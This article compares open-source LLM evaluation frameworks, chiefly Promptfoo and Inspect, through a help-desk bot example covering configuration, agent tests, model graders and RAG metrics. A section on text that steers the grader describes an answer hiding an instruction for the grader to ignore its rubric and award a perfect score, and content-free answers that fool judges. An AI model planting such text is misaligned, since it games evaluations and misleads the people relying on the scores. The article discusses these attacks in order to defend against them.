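# Promptfoo compared with other open-source LLM evaluation frameworks

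## How a test is written: configuration files and code

An LLM evaluation framework is a tool for testing software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can word a correct answer in many ways and may answer differently on the next run, so a conventional software test, which compares a program's output with one right answer, works badly. Developers instead run a fixed set of inputs through the model or application, score the outputs, and repeat the process after each change. They call this an evaluation, or eval. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, is one of several open-source evaluation frameworks.

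An eval has four parts. The test cases are the inputs, each with whatever the tool needs to judge the output. The target is the model or application under test. Scoring turns each output into a pass, a fail or a number, either by a fixed rule or by asking another language model (a grader model) to apply written criteria (a rubric). The report collects the scores so that people can compare runs. Every tool below handles at least some of these parts, and the tools differ mainly in whether a developer defines them in a configuration file that lists what to test or in a program that also controls how the test runs.

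- Promptfoo is a command-line tool and library, under the permissive MIT licence, that reads its tests from a configuration file.
- The OpenAI Evals library is a Python repository that OpenAI published in 2023, with a registry of ready-made evals and templates for new ones.
- The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a Python framework, developed with Meridian Labs, for testing the most capable models, and it comes with over 200 ready-made evals.
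- DeepEval, from the company Confident AI, is a Python library whose tests look like ordinary unit tests.
- Ragas is a Python library of metrics, best known for scoring applications that answer from retrieved documents.
- LangSmith is a platform from the company LangChain that records what an application did and runs evals on it.

"OpenAI Evals" is the name of both a library that anyone can download and run and a separate hosted product, which was a dashboard and programming interface on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI, a developer using the hosted product registered a schema for the test data and a list of "testing criteria", then uploaded the data, and OpenAI's servers ran the tests. OpenAI deprecated the hosted product in June 2026, and the advice to move to Promptfoo applies only to that product.

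LangSmith is only partly open source. Developers send records and start evals with client libraries that LangChain publishes under the MIT licence, but the platform that stores the data and displays the dashboards is proprietary.

### One test, six ways

Suppose a company runs a help-desk bot. An employee asks how long a password reset link lasts. The answer must say 15 minutes, and it must not make up any other policy. In Promptfoo the whole test fits in one YAML file (YAML is a plain-text format for structured settings):

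```yaml
prompts:
  - 'You are the IT help desk. Reset links last 15 minutes. {{question}}'
providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-luna
tests:
  - vars:
      question: How long does a password reset link last?
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: 15 minutes
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: States no policy other than the 15-minute limit
```

Promptfoo calls targets "providers", and an "assertion" is one check on an output. Promptfoo replaces the placeholder in curly braces with the question, calls the model, and applies both assertions. The `icontains` check searches the output for a piece of text, regardless of capitalisation. The `llm-rubric` check uses a grader model because no fixed rule can detect an invented policy.

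Here is the same test in Inspect, without its import lines:

```python
RUBRIC = """Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}
The answer should say {criterion} and state no other policy.
{instructions}"""

@task
def reset_link():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="How long does a password reset link last?",
            target="15 minutes")],
        solver=[
            system_message("You are the IT help desk. "
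                           "Reset links last 15 minutes."),
            generate()],
        scorer=[includes(), model_graded_qa(template=RUBRIC)])
```

An Inspect task joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the samples, and the field that Inspect calls `target` is the expected answer, not the system under test. The solver produces the output, in this case by setting the bot's instructions and calling the model once. The scorer judges the result. The developer gives the model's name on the command line at run time, so it isn't in the code. For a test this simple, the two versions contain nearly the same information, and the Python one is longer mostly because of the grader's template.

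The same test takes two files in the OpenAI Evals library. According to OpenAI's build guide, in a copy that Spice AI hosts, users put the data in a JSONL file (one JSON record per line) and register the eval in a separate YAML file. Each record holds the question and an `ideal` answer, and the YAML file names a template and holds the parameters. Tessl's guide to the library lists `Match` for exact answers, `Includes` for substrings, `FuzzyMatch` for looser overlap and `ModelBasedClassify` for a grader model. The help-desk test would need `Includes` to check for the 15 minutes and `ModelBasedClassify` to check for the invented policy.

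DeepEval follows pytest, the standard testing tool for Python. The developer writes a function whose name starts with `test_`, calls the bot inside it, wraps the question and answer in a test-case object, and asserts that the chosen metrics reach their thresholds (the lowest scores that count as a pass). LangSmith again keeps these pieces separate. It stores the questions and reference answers in a dataset on its platform, and the developer passes in a function that calls the bot, along with a few evaluator functions. An evaluator that checks for the 15 minutes can be one line of Python.

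In its simplest use, Ragas scores responses the bot has already produced. The developer collects the results in a table with columns for the question, the response, the retrieved text and a reference answer, then applies metrics to the rows. This makes Ragas easy to add to an existing system, but something else has to run the bot and fill the table.

### The grid, the fixed checks and the release gate

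Promptfoo's most distinctive design choice is that each run covers every combination of prompt, model and test case. A file with 2 prompts, 3 models and 50 test cases produces 2 × 3 × 50 = 300 outputs, which the web viewer shows in a grid with a row for each case and a column for each pairing of prompt and model. The riddle example in Promptfoo's *Getting started* has 1 prompt, 3 models and 15 riddles, which requires 45 model calls, plus the calls to the grader. A team choosing between two wordings of the help-desk prompt can use the grid to see whether one wording helps a small model but hurts a large one. The drawback is that the number of outputs grows quickly. Running each case three times to measure variation raises the 300 outputs to 900, and the cost assertion can't prevent the extra spending because it checks a response only after the model has produced it.

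Many of the checks need no grader model. Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* includes exact equality, substrings, regular expressions, valid JSON (optionally against a schema), valid SQL, word counts, cost and response time. Adding `not-` before a check's type reverses it. These checks cost little to run and always give the same result for the same output, but they don't account for meaning. For example, the `icontains` line above fails the answer "fifteen minutes" and passes "certainly longer than 15 minutes".

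Looser text measures don't necessarily help. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character edits between two strings, and Promptfoo's example allows up to 5. If the bot replies with only the duration, the wrong answer "25 minutes" passes because it is 1 edit away from "15 minutes", while the correct answer "fifteen minutes" fails because it is 7 edits away. A list of accepted spellings works better for this test, and Promptfoo supports this with its `icontains-any` assertion.

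A run can also stop a release. Continuous integration (CI) is the set of automatic checks that a service such as GitHub Actions runs when someone changes a program's code. The service treats any nonzero exit code from a program as a failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, `promptfoo eval` exits with code 100 when the pass rate falls below a threshold. The default threshold is 100%, so a single failed case makes the CI job fail. If the repository's settings require that job to pass, nobody can merge the change until the eval passes.

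The default is strict. If each of 50 cases passes 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 pass in only about 60% of runs (0.99 to the power 50). For the full grid of 300, the figure is about 5%, so most releases would be blocked even if the bot was decent and hadn't changed. A lower threshold would help, and Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* has a sample script that fails the build below 95%. The script divides successes by successes plus failures. Promptfoo counts errors, such as calls that time out, separately, so a run in which half the calls never finished could still score 100%. The guide's GitHub example starts the eval only when a prompt file or the configuration file changes. An edit to the code around the model would not trigger it, though it may affect the answer just as much.

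### The case for configuration

The argument for writing tests as configuration rests on a few premises, and they are not equally strong.

One argument for YAML is that most tests fill in a prompt, call the model and check the output, so a developer shouldn't have to rewrite that loop each time. This seems right for question-and-answer tests. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the same building blocks for both products: test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. The repetition is a reason to use a framework, but only a weak reason to prefer YAML, because a good library removes it too. For example, Inspect's version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, is a single short function that names a dataset, a one-call solver and a scorer.

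Another premise is that people who don't program can read the tests. Here configuration has a real advantage. The manager of the help desk knows what the reset policy is, can see "15 minutes" in the file above, and can correct it when the policy changes. Promptfoo will also take test cases from a spreadsheet. The advantage shrinks as the checks become cleverer, though. One of Promptfoo's introductory examples rewards short answers with this line of JavaScript:

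```javascript
Math.max(0, Math.min(1, 1 - (output.length - 100) / 900))
```

It gives full marks up to 100 characters, half marks at 550 and none at 1,000 or more. Few help-desk managers would work that out. Someone who can read a check may also not know which answers it lets through, as the "longer than 15 minutes" answer shows.

The last premise is that changes are easy to review. A new policy shows up as one changed line next to its prompt, and `promptfoo validate` catches a malformed file before anyone pays for a run. This is a strong advantage over a hosted dashboard, but it mostly disappears in a comparison with Inspect or DeepEval, because their Python files sit in the same repository and go through the same review. The remaining advantage is that a reviewer of a plain configuration file can be fairly sure that an edit changed only what the test checks, not how it runs.

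Configuration files are the better default for a team whose tests are mostly single questions with checkable answers and whose policy experts don't write code. For a team of Python programmers, the choice between configuration files and code is mostly a matter of preference.

### An agent that acts

Agents, which are models that use tools over many turns, are harder to test. Suppose the help-desk bot can now look up accounts and send reset links itself. An employee writes that Ana is locked out. The agent should find Ana's account, send a link that expires in 15 minutes, and touch nobody else's account. Its closing message is poor evidence that it did so. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome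 is whether the reservation exists in the database. The help-desk test therefore needs working tools, an account database that starts fresh for each case, a limit on how long the agent can run, and a way to inspect the database at the end.

In Inspect these needs map onto the task the developer already has. Only the lower half changes:

```python
solver=react(tools=[find_account(), send_reset_link()]),
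scorer=link_in_database(),
sandbox="docker",
message_limit=30
```

`react()` is a built-in agent that reasons, calls a tool, observes the result and repeats. The developer writes the two tools and the scorer as Python functions. A sandbox, often made with Docker, isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide explains that Inspect handles tool calls in its main process but can run the resulting work, such as a shell command, inside the sandbox. Each sample can have its own files there, and a scorer can run code there, which is how `link_in_database()` would check the outcome. The institute's *Sandboxes* page warns that the built-in `local` option shares the running eval's file system and is only for people already working inside another sandbox.

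An Inspect task can also use an agent built outside Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* connects agents from other frameworks by sending their model calls through Inspect. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* wraps the coding agent Claude Code so that it serves as a task's solver, alongside the usual dataset and scorer.

Promptfoo's answer is to treat the whole agent as the target and to look inside it afterwards. Leaving out the prompt and the tracing settings, the test might read:

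```yaml
providers:
  - file://helpdesk_agent.py
tests:
  - vars:
      request: Ana is locked out. Please send Ana a reset link.
    assert:
      - type: trajectory:tool-args-match
        value:
          name: send_reset_link
          args: {account: ana, expires_minutes: 15}
      - type: python
        value: file://check_database.py
```

The custom provider is a Python file that runs the agent. The `trajectory` assertion reads the trace, a step-by-step record of model and tool calls, and looks for a call with the right arguments. By default it ignores extra arguments, so a call that also contained `skip_identity_check: true` would pass. Setting the mode to `exact` closes that hole. Other assertions check the order of the tools or count the steps. One scores the choice of tools by F1, which balances precision (the share of the tools used that were expected) against recall (the share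 of the expected tools that the agent used):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the agent sends the link without looking up the account, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. This measure compares only tool names, so an agent that used both tools would get a perfect score even if it sent the link to the wrong person.

All the trajectory checks depend on the agent emitting a trace. For an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, Promptfoo shows a custom processor that converts the SDK's internal records into a format Promptfoo can receive. That is programming, and somebody has to maintain it. (DeepEval has the same requirement: DeepEval runs an instrumented agent on each item of a dataset and hands the finished trace to its metrics.)

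*Evaluate Coding Agents*, a Promptfoo guide, includes an example of what can go wrong without traces. It asks an agent to replace an insecure password function with one called bcrypt and then run the tests. The check passes if the agent's final message contains "bcrypt", then "pytest" or "test", then "passed" or "success". A message saying that the agent switched to bcrypt but the tests were unsuccessful would also pass, because "unsuccessful" contains "success". The guide notes that the output is only the agent's description of its work, and adds a script that opens the changed file and a trace check that pytest ran, but neither establishes that the tests passed.

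Isolation is Promptfoo's weakest area. For several coding agents, it can give each call a fresh copy of the working directory and delete the copy after scoring, but the guide warns that such a workspace "isn't a sandbox". An agent that can run shell commands can still open or change files outside its copy, so the guide tells developers to put untrusted agents in a container, which they have to supply themselves. The help-desk agent runs through a custom provider, so it wouldn't get a fresh copy at all. Promptfoo makes up to four calls at a time by default, so four test cases could change the same account database at once unless the developer prevents it.

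Inspect is the better fit for this kind of test because the environment, tools and limits are defined in the test, where a reviewer can see them. With Promptfoo, most of them are defined in the agent's own code or the setup around it. This is useful for testing the application exactly as customers use it, and a team that already runs its agent in a container loses little by using Promptfoo.

### A difference of degree

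Some tools combine configuration and code. The OpenAI Evals library is a Python project, but an eval made from its templates needs no code. According to Spice AI's mirror of OpenAI's README, the maintainers declined contributions with custom code but still accepted new YAML files for grader models. Inspect has a declarative helper that maps a dataset's columns to Inspect's fields.

Promptfoo allows code almost anywhere. According to Promptfoo's *Reference*, the configuration can be a JavaScript file, and hooks can run before or after the suite and each test. The sample hook there adds a test case, adds a check that every output is valid JSON, and, as a joke, changes each test's language to a pirate version of it. A non-programmer can't read a suite with a hook like that, because the configuration file doesn't show what will run. Anthropic's article also sketches agent tests in YAML, with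 entries such as `state_check` that fit on three lines, but somebody still has to write the program that checks the state.

### Moving a suite

Because the parts are so alike, test cases are usually easy to move from one tool to another. A file of 50 questions and expected answers needs little more than new column names. Most of the fixed checks have counterparts, but there are small differences that are easy to miss. For example, Inspect's `includes()` ignores case by default, so it corresponds to Promptfoo's `icontains` rather than `contains`, which is case-sensitive.

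Everything else takes more work to move. Under OpenAI's migration guide, developers rebuild each eval by hand, and cboisen, a user on OpenAI's forum, reported in *Deprecation notice* looking for a button to export a ready-made Promptfoo configuration and not finding one. OpenAI also cautions that similarity scores may differ in the new system and that a rebuilt grader, especially a model-based one, needs checking before developers rely on it to detect a decline in quality. Agent tests are even harder to move because custom solvers, tools and trace converters are programs written for one framework.

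When a team moves its tests to Promptfoo, a score may change because the grader is new or because the model answered differently. Promptfoo's `--model-outputs` option scores a file of existing answers without calling the model again. A team that saves its outputs before the move can run the new checks on the same answers and review each case where the old and new scores differ.

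## How a model grades open-ended answers

The help-desk test needs a grader model because no fixed check can catch an invented policy. Promptfoo offers a cheap intermediate option, `similar`, which converts the output and a reference answer into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and passes the output if the two are close enough. This method allows for rewording, but the embeddings of "the link lasts 50 minutes" and "the link lasts 15 minutes" will probably be very close too.

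### One rubric check from start to finish

Suppose the bot answers, "Reset links last 15 minutes. You can request three a day." The company has no daily limit. Promptfoo puts this output and the rubric from the configuration file, "States no policy other than the 15-minute limit", into a grading prompt and sends it to the grader model. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the prompt asks for a JSON object with three fields, which here might be:

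```json
{"reason": "Adds a limit of three links a day.", "score": 0.5, "pass": false}
```

Putting the reason first is sensible. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a grader can base its score on its explanation only if it writes the explanation first. Otherwise, the explanation can only justify a score already given. In its introduction to the Evals library, OpenAI (2024) also recommends letting the grader reason before it gives a verdict.

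By default, the grader gets only the output and the rubric, not the question or the company's policies, so with a rubric such as "Is the answer correct?" it would lack the information to judge. Whoever writes the rubric has to include the policy in it, and can insert the question with the placeholder `{{question}}`.

Promptfoo then converts the grader's reply into a pass or fail. The `pass` value in the reply determines the result unless a threshold is set. If the reply omits `pass`, any score above zero passes. When there is a threshold, the score must reach it, and the answer still fails if the reply explicitly sets `pass` to false.

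| Grader's reply | No threshold | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| pass = true, score = 1 | passes | passes |
| pass = true, score = 0 | passes | fails |
| pass = false, score = 1 | fails | fails |
| score = 0.1, no pass value | passes | fails |
| neither value | fails | fails |

The behavior in the second row is useful, though it looks like a bug. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* includes a grading prompt that counts points and always passes the test, so that a team can chart the score without blocking a release. The fourth row is more dangerous because almost every answer passes if a rubric asks only for a score with partial credit and the grader follows it literally.

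The simplest rubric for a release gate has the grading model answer true or false, with no threshold. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* cites research by the data company Databricks that found two- or three-point scales more consistent than scales of 1 to 10.

### The same answer under different graders

The tools ask their graders for rather different things:

| Grader | What the grader model decides | What it returns |
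|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo `llm-rubric` | Whether the output meets a rubric | Reason, score, pass value |
| Promptfoo `model-graded-closedqa` | Whether the output meets a criterion | Yes or no |
| Promptfoo `factuality` | How the output relates to a reference answer | One of five categories |
| OpenAI Evals library `ModelBasedClassify` | Whatever its template asks | One of a fixed set of choices |
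| Inspect `model_graded_qa` | Whether the answer meets a criterion | C (correct) or I (incorrect) |
| Inspect `model_graded_fact` | Whether the answer contains a fact | C or I |
| DeepEval `GEval` | How well the output does on a list of steps | Score from 0 to 1, with a reason |
| DeepEval `DAGMetric` | A series of narrow questions | The score attached to the branch it reaches |
| LangSmith `create_llm_as_judge` | Whatever its prompt asks | True or false by default, with a comment |

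Two of Promptfoo's graders, `factuality` and `model-graded-closedqa`, reuse prompts from the OpenAI Evals library. In that library, `ModelBasedClassify` gives a model the original prompt, the output and, optionally, an ideal answer, and has it choose from a fixed list. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals* lists three variants. The model can reason and then choose (`cot_classify`), choose and then reason, or only choose. One of OpenAI's examples has a model grade 194 database queries by comparing them with reference queries instead of running them, which would be a better test. The example includes a disclaimer that the grader may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones.

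The five factuality categories are easiest to see with a reference answer that has two parts, such as "Reset links last 15 minutes and work once":

- A, subset: "They last 15 minutes."
- B, superset: "They last 15 minutes, work once, and you can request three a day."
- C, same details: "You get a quarter of an hour and a single use."
- D, disagreement: "They last 25 minutes."
- E, a difference that doesn't matter: Promptfoo's own example is a distance to the Moon of 384,000 km where the reference has 384,400.

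According to Promptfoo's *Factuality*, every category except D passes by default. So the invented daily limit, which `llm-rubric` should fail, can pass as a superset, because nothing in the reference contradicts it. Promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality* suggests lowering the superset score if invented additions are a concern, and its sample configuration lowers it to 0.8. Any positive score passes, however, so 0.8 lowers the average score without making the answer fail. A team that wants to block additions has to set the superset score to 0.

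A sample German grading prompt in Promptfoo's documentation describes category E as "irrelevant". A grader following that wording could put an off-topic answer in E, and the answer would pass.

Inspect grades the first answer on the list differently. Its `model_graded_fact` prompt tells the grader to check whether the output contains the expected fact, and "They last 15 minutes" leaves out the single use. A grader that follows this instruction returns `I` (incorrect), which scores 0, while Promptfoo's `factuality` gives 1. If the developer turns on partial credit, Inspect's grader can award 0.5. The same answer and reference can therefore score 0, 0.5 or 1, so a team that switches tools can see its bot's measured accuracy change even if the bot hasn't changed.

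The tools also differ in how they handle an unreadable reply from the grader. Promptfoo counts a grader error as a failure, even for a negated check such as `not-llm-rubric`. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), marks the sample as unscored and leaves it out of the metrics, as UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains. If a grader passes 80 answers out of 100, fails 10 and gives unreadable replies for the other 10, Promptfoo's pass rate is 80% and Inspect's accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. Inspect's figure is the better estimate of the bot's quality if the unreadable replies occur at random, but it is misleading if they tend to occur on long or odd answers.

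DeepEval's best-known grader is G-Eval, a method from a 2023 research paper. The developer writes a criterion, a model expands it into evaluation steps, and the grader applies the steps to the output and gives a score. In the original method the score is an average over the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the result is 4.4, which separates answers that would otherwise tie at 4. However, the generated steps can vary, so two runs may apply slightly different tests. Developers can avoid this in DeepEval by writing the steps themselves. Promptfoo has a `g-eval` assertion that follows the same pattern. According to Promptfoo, it takes longer and uses more tokens (the units of text that model companies bill for) than `llm-rubric`.

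DeepEval's decision-tree metric leaves less to the grader's judgment. For the help-desk test, the first node could check whether the answer gives 15 minutes. If it doesn't, the score is 0. If it does, a second node checks whether the answer states any other policy, and the developer sets the score for each result of that check in advance. This method suits rules with a clear order but would be clumsy for grading tone.

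LangSmith's graders are evaluator functions, so developers can choose what they return. LangChain's open-source package *OpenEvals* includes a ready-made grader, and the quickstart on its PyPI page uses GPT-5.4 as the grading model.

### Which model does the grading

If the configuration file doesn't name a grader, Promptfoo picks one based on the credentials it finds. It uses an OpenAI model if it finds an OpenAI key and a Claude model if it finds an Anthropic key, and it has other defaults for Google, Mistral, GitHub and Azure. This is convenient for a first run but a problem later, because the same file can use one grader on a developer's laptop and another on the CI server.

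Promptfoo's documentation of November 2026 is also inconsistent about the default OpenAI grader. *LLM Rubric* and *Evaluating factuality* list GPT-5, while *Model-graded metrics* and Promptfoo's *OpenAI* page list GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is almost certainly the current default, since the *OpenAI* page already covers the newer GPT-6.2 models and the pages that list GPT-5 appear not to have been updated. *LLM Rubric* also describes the built-in grader as running at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's wording least random, but Promptfoo runs the GPT-6 Sol grader with reasoning on and sends it no temperature. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which is another reason to specify the grader, especially when comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

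One setting can make the target grade itself. In Promptfoo, `defaultTest.provider` fixes the target for every test, but Promptfoo also falls back on it as the grader if no other setting names one. The remedy is a second entry:

```yaml
defaultTest:
  provider: openai:gpt-6-luna    # target
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol   # grader
```

Without the last two lines, GPT-6 Luna would answer the employee and then grade its own answer.

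In Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers unless the developer names a grader. This happens in the short Inspect version of the help-desk test. In a comparison of three models, each one would have a different grader, so the scores wouldn't be comparable. Developers can name a grader on the command line. They can also mark the grader role as required, so that Inspect stops with an error if no grader is named, and they should probably do this in any shared eval.

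### How often graders are wrong

The standard early evidence on model grading is encouraging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng et al., 2023), GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans.

But a grader can agree with people about which answer they like and still misjudge which one is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, and the graders had to find the right one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored about 57% with a widely used grading prompt, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 75%. Current graders are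 far stronger, so these error rates no longer apply, but a grader still has trouble marking a question it couldn't answer itself. The help-desk rubric avoids most of this difficulty because it contains the answer.

The tools' main remedy is calibration, or comparing the grader with human labels before relying on it. Promptfoo recommends 30 to 50 varied examples, with people marking each answer as a pass or a fail. Its `echo` provider returns the stored answers instead of calling a model, so only the grader varies. The user rewrites the rubric until agreement with the human labels exceeds 90%, then tests it on a held-out set. If agreement is much lower there, the rubric is overfitted to the first set.

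This is good advice, though the agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If a grader agrees with people on 36 of 40 examples (90%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. And if 36 of the 40 answers were good, a grader that passed everything would also reach 90% without catching any bad answers. The labelled set should therefore contain plenty of failures, and the team should measure separately how many the grader catches. Calibration mainly takes the time of somebody who knows the policies, and it can't settle cases where the experts disagree.

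### Length, order and a model's own answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested for bias by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

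The order of the outputs matters mostly in comparisons, such as Promptfoo's `select-best`, which passes one output and fails the rest. Promptfoo recommends randomising the order, which spreads the error evenly between the candidates but doesn't remove it from any single verdict. It is safer to grade twice, reversing the order the second time, and accept only matching verdicts, but this doubles the number of grading calls. To reduce length bias, the guide suggests a rubric that penalises unnecessary text. Apart from these biases, `select-best` always picks a winner, even if every candidate invents a policy.

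Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model may favour its own answers simply because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Much of the preference among capable models was justified. It was harmful when a model had answered incorrectly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but favoured their own wrong answers more. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference.

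A strong argument against letting a target model grade itself is that it is least reliable on the answers the test is meant to catch. The usual remedy, which both OpenAI and Promptfoo recommend, is to use a different model as the grader. This works less well when the eval compares GPT with Claude, because a grader from OpenAI or Anthropic is related to one of the models being tested. A third company's model would be better in that case.

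### Several graders and fixed versions

Another remedy is to have several models vote. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In Promptfoo, a group of three rubric checks with a threshold of 0.66 passes when at least two pass. Inspect accepts a list of grader models and requires more than half of the whole panel to agree, so if one of three returns no readable grade and the other two disagree, the sample stays unscored.

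However, the models' independence is doubtful. If all three favor long answers, a majority vote won't correct that bias. Promptfoo's example uses three OpenAI models so that it runs with one API key, though the guide suggests swapping in another company's model for diversity. If each model passes 90% of good answers and their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to pass an answer would let through only 73% of the good ones.

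Using three graders that vote triples the cost of grading. At the prices Promptfoo lists, GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each grading call uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, grading 300 outputs costs about $1.80 with one grader and $5.40 with three. GPT-6 Luna would do one pass for 9 cents. These sums are small for a nightly run but add up for a team that tests every change. Putting a cheap fixed check before the rubric in the same test doesn't save money, because Promptfoo runs both. To save money, the fixed checks have to go in a separate, earlier eval.

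Grades can also drift when a company updates a model without changing its name. Promptfoo recommends pinning the grader to a dated version where one exists, running the held-out set every week, and investigating if the mean score moves by more than 0.1. Comparing the verdicts case by case would be better, because the mean stays the same if one good answer starts to fail and one bad answer starts to pass. Even a pinned model may not return the same grade twice, and companies eventually retire old versions, after which the new grader has to be calibrated again.

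### Text that steers the grader

The grader reads whatever the target wrote, including any instructions in it. In Promptfoo's example, an answer about cancelling a subscription ends with a hidden comment telling the grader to ignore its instructions and return a perfect score. A help-desk bot could produce such a comment if an employee asked it to repeat text that contained one.

Promptfoo defends against manipulation of the grader with a grading prompt that labels the output as untrusted, a strict reply format, and a second, cheaper grader that looks only for manipulation attempts. Promptfoo acknowledges that the tags around the output are not a security boundary. The strict format prevents malformed replies, but a manipulated grader can still return a well-formed "pass". The second grader reads the same hostile text as the first, so it could be manipulated too.

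Inspect goes further by marking the start and end of each field in its default prompts with a random code created for that grading request. The target wrote its answer before the code existed, so it can't forge a closing marker. Inspect also takes the last grade in the grader's reply, so a "GRADE: C" that the grader quotes from the answer doesn't count. Because the random codes make every grading prompt different, Inspect can't reuse cached grades, and scoring an old log again may not reproduce the original results.

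A grader protected against instructions hidden in an answer can still be fooled by an answer that contains none. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders with a question, a reference answer and a response that was only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". Many graders, including leading commercial models of the time, marked some of these responses as correct. A team can easily test for this by adding a few blank and content-free answers, marked as failures, to its labelled set.

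## How systems that retrieve documents are scored

So far the help-desk bot's prompt has contained its one policy. A real company has hundreds, and sending all of them with every question would be slow and expensive. The bot would instead search the policies and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the retrieved text is called the context.

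A RAG system can go wrong in either step. If the search misses the right passage, even a perfect model can only guess or decline to answer. If the search finds it, the model can still ignore it or add something that isn't there. Either failure could produce the wrong answer "The link lasts an hour", but a developer would fix the first by changing the search and the second by changing the prompt or the model. Promptfoo's *Evaluating RAG pipelines* therefore recommends testing the two steps separately. If the policy document itself is out of date, both steps can work correctly and the bot's answer can still be wrong. Only a reference answer that somebody keeps current will expose that mistake.

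### One answer and its scores

Suppose an employee asks how long a reset link lasts, and the search returns four one-sentence passages in this order:

1. An account locks after five failed sign-ins.
2. A reset link expires after 15 minutes.
3. Support is open from 8 am to 6 pm.
4. A reset link works only once.

The reference answer is "15 minutes, usable once". The bot answers, "15 minutes, and can be resent by text."

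Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three metrics that need no reference answer. One is faithfulness:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the context supports / all claims in the answer

A grader model splits the answer into short statements and checks each one against the retrieved passages. The passages support the statement about the 15 minutes but not the one about the text message, so faithfulness is 1/2.

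Context relevance measures how much of the retrieved text the bot needed:

context relevance = sentences needed to answer the question / all sentences in the context

Only the second passage is needed to say how long the link lasts, so the score is 1/4. Es and colleagues wanted to penalise unneeded text because long contexts cost more and models often missed information in the middle.

Answer relevance works backwards. A model reads the answer, writes *n* questions that it could be answering, and compares their embeddings with that of the real question *q*:

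answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

If three generated questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true. "The link lasts 25 minutes" would probably score as well as the correct answer, because both suggest the same question. "15 minutes" alone might score lower than either, because the model that writes the questions couldn't identify what lasts 15 minutes.

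The current Ragas documentation has two more metrics for the search. Ragas' *Context Recall* breaks the reference answer into claims:

context recall = claims in the reference that the context supports / all claims in the reference

The search found passages that support both the 15 minutes and the single use, so recall is 2/2 and the error came from the model.

Context precision measures whether the useful passages came first. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *ragR*, their version of the Ragas metrics for the programming language R:

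context precision = Σ (vₖ × Pₖ) / Σ vₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the passage at rank *k* is useful and 0 if it isn't, and Pₖ is the share of useful passages among the first *k*. Judged against the reference answer, the passages at ranks 2 and 4 are useful. P₂ is 1/2 and P₄ is 2/4, so the score is 0.5. If the search had ranked those two passages first and second, P₁ and P₂ would both be 1, and so would the score.

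| Metric | Original order | Useful passages first |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Context recall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context relevance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Context precision (by rank) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The faithfulness figures are based on the bot giving the same answer both times. None of these scores shows that the answer left out the single use. Faithfulness covers only what the answer contains, so an omission can be found only by comparing the answer with the reference answer, as Promptfoo's `factuality` does.

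Context precision also has a limitation. Rehman and colleagues point out that passages below the last useful one don't affect it. Adding 96 irrelevant passages to the bottom of the reordered list would leave precision at 1.0 but lower context relevance to 1/100. A search that returned only the expiry passage would also have a precision of 1.0, but a recall of 1/2.

### What Promptfoo measures

Some comparison tables say that Promptfoo has no retrieval metrics. This is wrong. Its `context-recall` and `context-relevance` assertions score the search, and `context-faithfulness` and `answer-relevance` score the answer. The last of these follows the method in the Ragas paper, according to Promptfoo's *Answer Relevance*. If the bot returns its passages along with its answer, the test might read:

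```yaml
tests:
  - vars:
      query: How long does a password reset link last?
    assert:
      - type: context-faithfulness
        transform: output.answer
        contextTransform: output.passages
        threshold: 0.9
      - type: context-recall
        contextTransform: output.passages
        value: Reset links last 15 minutes and work once
        threshold: 1
```

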